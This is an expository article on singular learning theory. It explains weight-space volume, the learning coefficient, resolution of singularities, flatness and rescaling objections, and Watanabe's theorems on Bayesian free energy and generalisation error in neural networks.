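# Singular learning theory: weight-space volume, simplicity and generalisation in neural networks

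## The generalisation puzzle and the terms needed to state it

Singular learning theory studies statistical models in which many different settings of the adjustable numbers give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe founded it in the late 1990s using tools from algebraic geometry, and from the start he had neural networks in mind, among other models. Researchers now use it to argue about generalisation, the ability of a trained network to predict well on data it has not seen. The argument is roughly that simple solutions take up more room among a network's possible settings, so training tends to find them, and that simple solutions predict well. However, Watanabe's theorems concern an idealised Bayesian learner with unlimited data, and nobody trains large networks that way.

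A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Each setting of its d weights is a point in a d-dimensional weight space. The loss of a setting is its average error on a set of examples. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly computes the loss on a small random batch of examples and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers that loss.

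### Networks that fit random labels

Statisticians have long warned that a model with more parameters than examples will memorise the examples, including their noise, and predict new ones badly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that this warning fits neural networks poorly. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks, and trained standard image networks on it twice, once with the true labels and once with every training label replaced by a random one. One of the networks, a small version of the Inception architecture, had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for each of the 50,000 training photographs.

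With the true labels, this network classified every training photograph correctly and 85.75% of the test photographs. With random labels, it also fitted every training photograph but scored 9.78% on the test set, about as well as guessing among ten classes. Both runs used the same training settings, and training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a bigger Inception network matched 95.20% of roughly a million random labels across 1,000 categories.

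The number of parameters cannot distinguish the two cases, because the network is the same in both. The usual precautions against overfitting cannot distinguish them either, because Zhang and colleagues had turned off data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Turning both back on raised test accuracy on the true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

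Classical learning theory guarantees that if the class of prediction rules a method can return is small enough for the amount of data, training error is close to true error for every rule in the class. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why random labels rule out applying this guarantee to SGD on the grounds that it reaches only a small part of what the network could express. The guarantee holds whatever the labels are, and no rule can predict random labels on new pictures. If SGD could reach only a small class, its training error on random labels would therefore have been high too, but it was not.

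These results do not show that networks generalise badly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that bounds based only on the architecture are usually too weak, and that an informative bound must also take account of the trained weights, the data or the algorithm. A network that can memorise random labels could presumably also fit all 50,000 true labels while getting most other photographs wrong, if wrongly labelled extra pictures were added to its training set. Weights that fit the true labels but generalise badly therefore exist, and the question is why ordinary training does not end up at them.

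### A distribution over weights

Singular learning theory approaches the question through Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weight space that expresses which settings of the weights are plausible before any data arrive. It then reweights each setting by how well it fits the data, which gives the posterior. The empirical loss L_n(w) is the average, over n training examples, of the negative log probability that weights w gave to the right answer. The posterior density at w is proportional to the prior density times e^(−nL_n(w)). The learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior, instead of picking one setting.

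The population loss L(w) is the same average over the true source of the data instead of a finite sample. It equals a constant that does not depend on the weights, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence K(w) from the truth to the model. This divergence is the average, over data from the true source, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so if the model can represent the truth, K(w) measures how far the predictions at w fall short of the best possible.

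The Fisher information matrix is a d × d matrix that measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. If the matrix sends some direction to zero, it has no inverse, and a small step in that direction leaves the predictions unchanged to first order.

### Regular and singular models

In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) calls a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere (for this matrix, the same as being invertible). A model that fails either condition is singular. Statisticians call a model that fails the first condition non-identifiable.

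A line through the origin is enough to show the difference. Suppose outputs equal a fixed slope times x plus Gaussian noise of variance one, with inputs scaled so that x² averages one. The model f(x) = ax is regular because each slope corresponds to exactly one value of the weight a, and the Fisher information is 1 everywhere.

The slope can also be written as a product, f(x) = abx. The available lines are exactly the same, but the settings (2, 3), (6, 1) and (−1, −6) all give slope 6. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the Fisher matrix of regression networks. Up to a constant factor, the matrix here has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is a²b² − (ab)², which is zero at every setting, because raising a by one per cent and lowering b by one per cent leaves the product almost unchanged.

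The true slope s determines how degenerate the best solutions are, because K(a, b) = ½(ab − s)². If s = 1, the perfect solutions form a smooth curve, the hyperbola ab = 1. The loss is flat along this curve and rises quadratically across it. If s = 0, the perfect solutions are the two axes, which cross at the origin, where the loss does not rise quadratically in any direction. Increasing both weights by 0.1 from (1, 1) when s = 1 raises the loss by about 0.022. The same move from (0, 0) when s = 0 raises it by 0.00005, which is 441 times less. The true function when s = 0 is a flat line, which is also the simplest function the model can express. The theory's account of simplicity starts from such coincidences between degeneracy and simplicity.

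### Where networks get their redundancy

Real networks are redundant in several ways. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, lists them all for networks with one layer of hidden neurons that each compute a·tanh(bx + c), where tanh is an S-shaped function, b is the incoming weight, c is the bias and a is the outgoing weight.

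Every setting of the weights has some redundancy. Swapping two neurons, or flipping the sign of all three numbers in one neuron, does not change the network's output. Ten neurons therefore have 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent arrangements. These copies are isolated from one another, though, and the loss around each one can still be bowl-shaped.

Other redundancy appears only at special settings:

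- If a neuron's outgoing weight a is zero, it contributes nothing, so b and c can take any values at all.
- If its incoming weight b is zero, it contributes a constant, which can move into the bias of the output.
- If two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Outgoing weights of 2 and 3 do the same job as 5 and 0, or 100 and −95. (If the incoming weight and bias are exact negatives, only the difference matters.)

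In each of these cases, a smaller network could compute the same function. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) describes how to compress the network by removing the idle neuron or merging the duplicates. Farrugia-Roberts builds on a 1992 theorem by Héctor Sussmann, who proved the converse, that any network whose function could be computed with fewer neurons has at least one of these redundancies.

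If the best prediction rule needs six neurons and the network has ten, every setting that implements the rule perfectly is redundant in this way, even though a setting drawn at random has probability zero of being redundant. Farrugia-Roberts also shows that the equivalent settings then form one connected set, joined by straight segments along which the function never changes.

A ReLU neuron passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the network's output unchanged. Murfet and colleagues use this to show that the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network has no inverse at any nontrivial setting of the weights. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet called such scaling symmetries boring. They prove that a network is singular, but if they were the only degeneracy,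 one could divide them out and continue as before. He is interested in how different solutions are degenerate to different degrees.

### Why the classical penalty fails

To compare two models, a Bayesian asks what probability each one, averaged over its prior, gave to the observed data. Minus the logarithm of that probability is the free energy, and lower is better. For regular models and large n, the free energy is approximately

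nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n,

where ŵ is the best-fitting setting. Gideon Schwarz published this formula in 1978, and it goes by the name of the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. The penalty has a geometric meaning, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, spells out. As data accumulate, the posterior shrinks to a ball around the right weights with a radius of order 1/√n. In d dimensions the prior volume of that ball is of order n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that volume is (d/2) log n. Every parameter costs half a log n.

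The penalty for the small Inception network above is about 8.9 million. A model with no weights, which gives each of the ten classes equal probability, would have a free energy of about 115,000 on the same 50,000 photographs, so this criterion would always favour it over the network. Murfet and colleagues describe the reasoning as a serious mathematical error, because the derivation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian around a single peak, and a singular model has no such peak. The Gaussian formula also divides by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, which is zero for abx.

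With a true slope of 1, the posterior of the abx model narrows across the hyperbola but not along it, so the correct penalty is ½ log n. BIC's penalty is log n, twice its penalty for the model ax, although both models contain exactly the same lines and differ only in how the slope is written. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) points out that the older Akaike criterion rests on the same assumption and also fails for singular models. Watanabe's corrected formula replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient λ, the rate at which the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the permitted error goes to zero.

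### From algebraic geometry to AI alignment

In the 1999 conference paper *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, Watanabe proved the corrected formula for a general class of non-identifiable models and worked it out for a network of two tanh neurons. KAKEN's *2000 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, a grant report, lists the finding that prediction accuracy follows from how the volume of near-optimal parameters scales. Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* followed in 2009. For years, the people working on the subject were mostly Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, largely in Japan. A 2020 paper by Murfet, Wei and colleagues, which later work cites as Wei et al. (2022), presented the theory to deep learning researchers as one that applied to their own models. AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people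 intend, took it up from about 2022. Murfet told AXRP that when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked what the theory could offer alignment, the first answer was that it probably could not help. By mid-2023, Murfet, Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and others were turning it into a research programme called developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside networks during training.

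### Three claims

The case for singular learning theory as an explanation of generalisation joins three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

- Volume: simple solutions fill more of weight space than complicated ones.
- Search: training finds solutions that fill a large volume more easily than solutions that fill a small one.
- Prediction: the solutions that fill a large volume predict better on new data.

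The volume claim is geometric, so in principle one can settle it by calculation once "simple" is defined, but defining it is hard. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the length of a description depends on the language used, and that counting parameters is no better because the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter α, yet as a class they have infinite capacity in the classical sense.

The search claim is about an algorithm, SGD, which starts at one point and follows the slope without measuring volume at any step. A Bayesian posterior does take volume into account, because it adds up probability over whole regions. Levine notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD, and Murfet told AXRP that nobody has rigorously justified the step from one to the other. SGD also had no difficulty finding weights that memorised random labels, so any preference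 it has can only be among settings that fit the training data. Some researchers leave SGD out and draw weights at random to test the volume hypothesis, which says that settings that generalise well fill most of the volume among those that fit the training data.

Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation, and they suspect that people often invoke "simplicity" where a theorem is needed. Watanabe proved a theorem linking a small learning coefficient (λ) to low error, but it applies to Bayesian predictions, which average over many parameter settings, rather than to individual models. λ also depends on the true source of the data and on the prior, so it is not a property of a prediction rule alone. Levine therefore takes "simpler" in this theory to mean a smaller λ, not fewer parameters.

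## How the volume of good weights is measured near a solution

Testing whether simple solutions fill more of weight space requires a definition of how much space a solution fills. If the population loss has a local minimum at a setting w* of the weights, then some ball around w* contains no setting with a lower loss. For a tolerance ε, V(ε) is the volume of the settings in that ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by at most ε. This volume depends on the arbitrary choice of ε, so the theory uses the rate at which V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero.

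For a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, each weight can move by an amount proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Watanabe found a law that also covers degenerate solutions, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single solution:

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The sign ~ means the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as ε goes to zero. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is a positive rational number no larger than d/2, and the multiplicity m is a whole number from 1 to d. The constant c contains the factors that do not depend on ε, such as the steepness of the loss and the size of the ball. The law holds if the loss is analytic near w*, meaning that it equals a convergent power series there.

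### Worked volumes

Two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, are enough to show the effects of λ and m. Their possible values form a square of area 4, which the table uses in place of the ball.

| Loss | Near-optimal region | Exact area | Area at ε = 0.0001 | λ | m | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | disc of radius √ε | πε | 0.0003 | 1 | 1 | π |
| a² | strip of width 2√ε | 4√ε | 0.04 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
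| a²b² | cross around both axes | 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 0.22 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| a²b⁴ | cross, wider around the line b = 0 | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | 0.76 | 1/4 | 1 | 8 |

For a²b², a setting qualifies if |ab| is at most 0.01. When a is within 0.01 of zero, every b qualifies. For larger a, b must be within 0.01/|a| of zero. Adding up these ranges gives an area of 0.04 × (1 + 4.6), or about 0.22, which is more than 700 times the area of the disc. The volume law keeps only the term that dominates as ε goes to zero, here 2√ε log(1/ε). At this tolerance that term is about 0.18, which is still 18% too low.

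The model f(x) = abx, whose slope is the product ab, has the loss ½a²b² when the true slope is zero and ½(ab − 1)² when the true slope is one. The factor ½ affects only c. When the true slope is one, the near-optimal region is a thin strip along the hyperbola ab = 1. Both cases have λ = 1/2, but m is 1 when the true slope is one and 2 when it is zero. The simpler function therefore has more volume in this model, but only by a logarithmic factor.

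For a² + b² and a², λ is half the number of directions in which the loss is not flat, but this does not hold in general. On a line, the loss w⁴ stays below ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001 the interval is 0.2 long, compared with 0.02 for w². Counting non-flat directions would give λ = 1/2, because w⁴ is not flat in its only direction. Counting directions with non-zero curvature would give λ = 0, because the second derivative of w⁴ is zero at w = 0. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, the first post in an online introduction to the theory, calls this kind of answer ridiculous, since a model with no effective dimensions ought to have a loss of zero everywhere.

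Levine weights the volume by the prior density. A smooth prior that is positive at the solution changes only c, but one that is zero there can change λ. For example, with the loss w² and a prior density proportional to w², λ rises from 1/2 to 3/2.

### What the exponent and the constant do

When m = 1, making the tolerance 100 times stricter divides the volume by 100^λ. The volume shrinks 100-fold at λ = 1 and 10¹⁰-fold at λ = 5, the value for a regular model with ten weights. Lau and colleagues express this in terms of information. Halving an already small tolerance adds about λ bits to the information needed to pick out the near-optimal region from the ball. For a regular model with as many weights as the small Inception network, each halving would add 824,701 bits. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, interpret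 2λ as a local effective dimension, which equals the number of weights in a regular model and is smaller at a degenerate solution.

A smaller λ guarantees a larger volume only when ε is small enough. At any fixed tolerance, c can make the volume with the larger λ bigger. For example, the loss 10⁸w⁴ has λ = 1/4 and the loss w² has λ = 1/2. At ε = 0.0001, the near-optimal interval for 10⁸w⁴ is only 0.002 long, a tenth of the length for w². The two intervals are equally long at ε = 10⁻⁸, and the interval for 10⁸w⁴ is longer only when ε is smaller than that.

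With many weights, the loss with the smaller λ can have the larger near-optimal volume only at tolerances too small to use in practice. For example, consider two losses on 1,000 weights, each between −1 and 1. The first is the sum of the squares of all the weights, which gives λ = 500. The second is 100 times the sum of the squares of only 980 of them, which gives λ = 490. The other 20 weights don't affect the second loss at all, but its near-optimal volume is larger only when the tolerance ε is below about 10⁻⁹⁵.

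Murfet and colleagues separate the effect of λ on volume from the effect of curvature for solutions whose only degeneracy is a set of exactly flat directions. Up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the volume is λ log(1/ε) plus half the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures in the remaining directions. Only the λ term grows as the tolerance ε shrinks, but at a fixed tolerance both terms affect the volume. Comparing λ values is therefore a way to compare volumes only if the tolerance that matters in practice is small enough, which can't be determined from the formula alone.

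### Copies, and local and global coefficients

The 3.7 billion equivalent arrangements of ten tanh neurons do not change λ. If these copies sit at separate points, their total volume is 3.7 billion times the volume around one of them at every small tolerance, so only c increases. All else being equal, a solution without copies but with λ smaller by 1 would have more volume than all the copies combined once ε fell below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In practice, the factor mostly cancels when two solutions in the same network are compared, since nearly every solution has the same number of copies.

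Continuous redundancy does change λ. Suppose the true function is zero and we fit it with a single neuron a·tanh(bx + c₀) with bias c₀. Setting a = 0 fits perfectly whatever b and c₀ are. Near a typical solution of this kind, the loss is proportional to a², so λ = 1/2, whereas a regular model with three weights has λ = 3/2.

So far λ has described the neighbourhood of one solution, and Lau and colleagues call it the local learning coefficient (LLC). Applying the same formula to the whole weight space, with w* at the lowest loss anywhere, gives Watanabe's global learning coefficient. According to the lecture slides *Singular learning theory* (Pepin Lehalleur, 2024), the global coefficient is the smallest of the local ones, and as ε goes to zero the volume concentrates around the points with that smallest coefficient.

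The loss w²(w − 1)⁴ has two perfect solutions. Near w = 0 it behaves like w², with λ = 1/2, and near w = 1 it behaves like (w − 1)⁴, with λ = 1/4. The interval around 1 is about ten times as long as the interval around 0 at ε = 0.0001, and 100 times as long at ε = 10⁻⁸. The global λ is 1/4, and the solution at w = 0 has no effect on it.

The ball must be small enough that the local coefficient describes the chosen solution. For the loss a²b², the setting (0.5, 0) has m = 1, but a ball that also included the origin would give m = 2. The definition also requires the chosen point to be a minimum. Levine notes that at a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions, the volume of settings with loss at most ε above the saddle does not shrink to zero as ε does, so λ would need a different definition there.

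### Resolution of singularities

Simple integration gave the areas in the table, but it is rarely possible for a real model. Mathematicians instead change coordinates until the loss becomes a product of powers. For a product w₁^(k₁) × w₂^(k₂) × …, λ is the smallest of the fractions 1/k₁, 1/k₂ and so on, and m is the number of these fractions equal to λ. For a²b² the fractions are 1/2 and 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For a²b⁴ they are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

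The loss a² + b² is a sum, so the rule does not apply directly. In polar coordinates, with distance r from the origin and angle θ, the loss is r². A small patch spanning dr and dθ has area r dr dθ, and the calculation must include this factor of r, the Jacobian of the change of coordinates. If the Jacobian contains a coordinate to the power h and the loss contains it to the power k, the fraction for that coordinate becomes (h + 1)/k. Here h = 1 and k = 2, so λ = 1, which matches the disc calculation.

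The loss a²b²(a + b)², one of Pepin Lehalleur's examples, is zero on three lines that cross at the origin. In polar coordinates it is r⁶ times a function of the angle that vanishes quadratically in the direction of each line. The coordinate r contributes (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3, and each line contributes 1/2. The smallest fraction is 1/3, so the crossing is more degenerate than any other point on the lines, and its neighbourhood dominates the volume. With only two lines, as in a²b², the crossing and the lines both give 1/2, and this tie produces the logarithm.

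In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that suitable coordinates exist for every real analytic function, though finding them can take many steps and several overlapping patches. The method is called resolution of singularities. Different resolutions of the same loss give the same λ, which is always a rational number because h and k are whole numbers. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold. It is a threshold in the sense that, as s increases, the integral of the excess loss to the power −s near the solution stops being finite at s = λ. For the loss w², the integral of |w|^(−2s) is finite only when s is below 1/2, so λ = 1/2.

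Hironaka's theorem guarantees a resolution, but computing one is usually impractical, as Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, point out. For polynomials in two weights there is a shortcut:

- Plot each term aⁱbʲ as the point (i, j).
- Shade everything above and to the right of each point, then fill in any dents to make the region convex.
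- Find the point (δ, δ) where the diagonal enters the region. In suitable coordinates, λ = 1/δ.

For a² + b², the diagonal enters at (1, 1), so λ = 1. It also enters at (1, 1) for the expanded form of (a − b)², but the true λ is 1/2 because the near-optimal region is a strip. Using a − b as a coordinate moves the entry point to (2, 2), which gives the correct value. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found the first algorithm that computes λ exactly for every two-variable polynomial with rational coefficients, and they proved a limit on the number of steps it takes.

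They applied it to small networks that have two parameters in total, use squaring as the activation function and repeat the same weight matrix in every layer. When the true function is zero and both parameters are set to zero, λ is 3/4 for one layer, 1/4 for two and 3/28 for three, while half the parameter count is always 1. Adding layers makes the solution more degenerate here, probably because repeating the weights raises the power at which the loss vanishes.

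### Flatness and the rescaling objection

The idea that networks generalise better from flat minima predates its use in singular learning theory. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 1997, defining a flat minimum as a large connected region where the error stays roughly constant. Later researchers often measured flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures in different directions.

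At a minimum that really is a quadratic bowl, the Hessian H determines the constant in the volume law:

c = (2π)^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1) √det H),

where Γ(d/2 + 1), a generalised factorial, depends only on the number of weights. Every such minimum has λ = d/2, so λ cannot distinguish a wide bowl from a narrow one, but the Hessian can. At a degenerate minimum the determinant is zero and the formula breaks down. Lau and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work that used the logarithm of the determinant to measure the flatness of neural networks.

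Other summaries of the Hessian, such as its largest eigenvalue, still exist at a degenerate minimum, but they can be the same for losses with different λ. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have a Hessian of zero at the origin, but their learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/6. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves that the local coefficient λ is at least half the rank of the Hessian (the number of directions with non-zero curvature). The bound holds because directions without curvature can only add to λ. For example, the loss a² + b⁴ has a Hessian of rank 1 at the origin, and λ = 3/4.

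Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection to flatness. ReLU networks have a scaling symmetry: multiplying all the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number α and dividing all the weights out of it by α changes the curvatures but not the function. At any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, a suitable α makes its largest eigenvalue as large as one likes. In deeper networks, rescaling can do this to many eigenvalues at once. For any sharp minimum that generalises badly, there could therefore be an even sharper one that generalises well.

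The abx model has the same symmetry. With a true slope of one, the settings (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (100, 0.01) all compute f(x) = x, yet the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2 at (1, 1), about 100 at (10, 0.1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01). Ranking these settings by sharpness therefore ranks them by something that has no effect on predictions. The local learning coefficient is 1/2 at all three.

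Measuring volume directly does not by itself avoid the problem. Dinh and colleagues also proved that if the weights can be arbitrarily large, the connected region around any minimum where the loss stays within ε of its value at that minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. In the abx model, the strip along the hyperbola narrows as it runs outwards, but too slowly for its area to be finite. V(ε) is finite because its definition restricts the region to a ball, or because a prior assigns little probability to distant settings.

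Lau and colleagues prove that rescaling does not change λ, and nor does any other change of coordinates that is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Near the solution, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. The new V(ε) therefore lies between two fixed multiples of the old one, so the exponent λ and the power of the logarithm stay the same. The argument works only in the limit of small ε. At any given tolerance, V(ε) depends on the coordinates, and so does c.

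Other work has tried to improve sharpness instead. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses the entropy of the Hessian to define a measure that stays the same when the layers of a ReLU network are rescaled, but can still change under non-linear changes of coordinates. λ also stays the same under non-linear changes that are smooth and have a smooth inverse.

Without that condition, λ can change. Replacing a weight w by u³ leaves the set of available functions unchanged, and each w still corresponds to one u, but the inverse, the cube root, is not smooth at zero. The loss w² becomes u⁶, and λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Dinh and colleagues include this reparametrisation among those they use to illustrate their objection. The objection about rescaled layers does not apply to λ, but λ still depends on how the architecture turns weights into functions. Two architectures that express the same functions can assign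 different coefficients to the same function.

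## What is proved about Bayesian learning

A Bayesian learner adds up probability over whole regions of weight space, so the volume of near-optimal weights affects what it learns. Watanabe used the volume law V(ε) ~ cε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) to prove formulas for the learner's free energy and its average error on new data. In both formulas, the learning coefficient λ replaces the d/2 of a regular model.

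### From volume to free energy

The probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gives to the n training examples is the integral of e^(−nL_n(w)) over the prior. Let w₀ be a setting with the lowest population loss. Dividing by e^(−nL_n(w₀)), which does not depend on w, leaves e^(−nK_n(w)), where K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w₀) is the excess loss on the training data. With plenty of data, K_n(w) is close to its population value K(w). The derivation is easiest if we ignore the difference at first and study

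Z(n) = ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior density.

This integral has one dimension for every weight, but the exponential depends on the weights only through K(w). We can therefore group settings by loss level. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all settings with K(w) at most ε. The settings with excess loss between ε and ε + dε have probability V′(ε) dε, and the integral becomes one-dimensional:

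Z(n) = ∫ e^(−nε) V′(ε) dε.

If V(ε) = cε^λ, then V′(ε) = cλε^(λ−1). Substituting t = nε moves every n outside the integral:

Z(n) = cλ n^(−λ) ∫ t^(λ−1) e^(−t) dt = c Γ(λ + 1) n^(−λ).

Minus the logarithm of this is λ log n plus a constant, and the λ log n term is the penalty in Watanabe's formula. For a quadratic bowl, λ = d/2, which gives the BIC penalty. If m > 1, the volume law also contains a power of log(1/ε) = log n − log t. For large n, this contributes a factor of (log n)^(m−1), which lowers the penalty by (m − 1) log log n.

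The volume law holds only for small ε, which is enough here because e^(−nε) makes the contribution of larger losses negligible. The same integral gives an average excess loss of λ/n when each setting has weight e^(−nK(w)), so λ/n is the tolerance that matters to a Bayesian learner. At that tolerance, the solution with the smaller λ does not always have the larger volume. Suppose a model has two solutions with the same prior density, and the loss is 10⁸w⁴ near the first and w² near the second. The first has the smaller λ, but it gets more of the posterior than the second only with more than about 91 million examples.

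### Noise in the training data

The derivation so far has replaced the training loss with the population loss. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, writes the relation between them as

nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) ξ_n(w),

where ξ_n is a random term whose typical size does not grow with n. At the loss levels that matter, nK(w) is a moderate number, so the noise is moderate too. It should therefore change the constant in the free energy but not the λ log n.

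Computing ξ_n requires dividing by √K(w), which gives 0/0 at a perfect solution. For example, if there are two weights a and b, and K = ½(a² + b²), then ξ_n equals Z₁ cos θ + Z₂ sin θ up to a constant factor, where Z₁ and Z₂ are random numbers that depend on the data and θ is the direction of (a, b) from the origin. The origin has no direction, so ξ_n has no single value there. In polar coordinates, θ remains a separate coordinate even when the distance is zero, so the expression is well defined. Resolution of singularities makes ξ_n well defined in the same way for every analytic loss that meets a condition on its variance. The proof also uses it to obtain λ and m.

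The full theorem, as Watanabe states it in the 2012 paper, is

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n,

where F_n is the free energy and R_n is a random remainder whose distribution converges to a fixed one as n grows. The model f(x) = abx shows the size of the terms. At n = 10,000, log n is 9.2 and log log n is 2.2. The penalty is 4.6 if the true slope is one and 2.4 if it is zero, compared with 9.2 under BIC. These figures leave out R_n, which does not shrink and could be as large as the difference between them.

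The first term contains w₀, which is unknown in practice. BIC replaces w₀ with the best-fitting setting ŵ, which lowers the result by d/2 on average for a regular model that can represent the truth. Watanabe warns that the reduction is much larger in a singular model, so the substitution is not appropriate there.

Cullen and colleagues split the free energy differently, into the average of nL_n(w) over the posterior and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior. In the noise-free calculation, the average exceeds its minimum by only λ, so nearly all of λ log n comes from the divergence, which measures how far the data have narrowed the learner's distribution over weights.

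### Why the average error is λ/n

The free energy also determines how well the learner predicts. After seeing the first n examples, the learner gives example n + 1 a probability equal to the probability of all n + 1 examples divided by the probability of the first n. The loss on the new example is the negative logarithm of this ratio, which is F_(n+1) − F_n.

Now average over all possible data sets. The expected free energy is nL(w₀) + λ log n plus smaller terms, so adding one example increases it by

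L(w₀) + λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ L(w₀) + λ/n.

L(w₀) is the lowest loss that any setting of the weights can reach. If the model can represent the truth, no predictor can have a lower average loss than L(w₀). The generalisation error G_n is the Bayesian predictor's loss minus L(w₀). Its expected value is λ/n plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n, and the multiplicity affects only those terms.

This derivation is not quite a proof, because a remainder that converges could still change by more than 1/n from one example to the next. Watanabe completes the proof by computing the error directly from the posterior in the resolved coordinates.

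The sum λ/1 + λ/2 + … + λ/n is roughly λ log n, so the complexity penalty is the total extra loss the learner accumulates when predicting the examples one at a time, each before seeing the answer.

Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, compared the formula with simulated learning in six models of increasing size. For the four models large enough to represent the truth, λ/n was 0.027, 0.030, 0.032 and 0.034. The average simulated errors were 0.0284, 0.0308, 0.0330 and 0.0350, about 3 to 5 per cent higher. The two smallest models had errors of 6.2 and 3.0, because no setting of their weights came close to the truth.

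### Averaged predictions and single networks

The λ/n result applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, whereas a trained network is a single setting of the weights. The closest Bayesian counterpart is a single setting drawn at random from the posterior. Watanabe calls its expected error the Gibbs error, which depends on a second quantity, the singular fluctuation ν.

To define ν, take the log probability that the model gives to one training example and compute its variance across the posterior. Add up these variances over all n examples. Half of the expected total, in the limit of large n, is ν. Watanabe proved that λ and ν together determine four expected errors, which the table gives after multiplying by n:

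| Predictor and data | General formula | Regular model |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average, new data | λ | d/2 |
| Posterior average, training data | λ − 2ν | −d/2 |
| One posterior draw, new data | λ + ν | d |
| One posterior draw, training data | λ − ν | 0 |

Each error is the learner's loss minus the true distribution's loss on the same data, so the training error can be negative when the learner has fitted some of the noise.

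In the regular model f(x) = ax, the centre of the posterior typically differs from the true slope by about 1/√n, and a random draw from the posterior differs from the centre by about the same amount. These two deviations contribute equally to the expected error of a single draw, so that error is 1/n, twice the 1/(2n) error of the averaged predictions.

In regular models λ and ν both equal d/2, so a smaller λ always means a smaller Gibbs error. In singular models λ and ν generally differ. The model with the smaller λ then has the smaller error for averaged predictions when n is large, but not necessarily for single draws. The table also shows that the gap between test and training error is 2ν/n for both kinds of predictor, with no λ term.

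The role of λ shrinks further for a learner that concentrates on the best fits. Statisticians can sharpen the posterior by raising each example's probability to a power β, the inverse temperature. The expected error of a single draw is then λ/(nβ) + ν/n, according to *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009). As β increases, the learner approaches maximum likelihood, which picks the best-fitting weights, and the first term vanishes, leaving ν/n. The value of ν can also depend on β.

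Watanabe also analyses maximum likelihood. Under a mild condition, picking ŵ lowers the training loss and raises the loss on new data by the same amount. That amount is proportional to the largest value of ξ_n² over all the perfect solutions, divided by n. A singular model can have a large set of perfect solutions, and the maximum over a larger set tends to be larger. Murfet and colleagues write the resulting error as C/n and note that C is generally greater than λ in singular models. The redundancy that lowers the error of averaged predictions can therefore also make a single best fit overfit more.

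Researchers compared the predictions of a single trained network with predictions averaged over sampled weights, using small networks with three inputs and three outputs. They trained each network by gradient descent, froze its early layers, and sampled weights for the last one or two layers. In all four architectures, the averaged predictions had a lower error than the single trained network. In one of the ReLU networks, the error fell roughly as 5.3/n for the single network and 3.1/n for the average over the last two layers.

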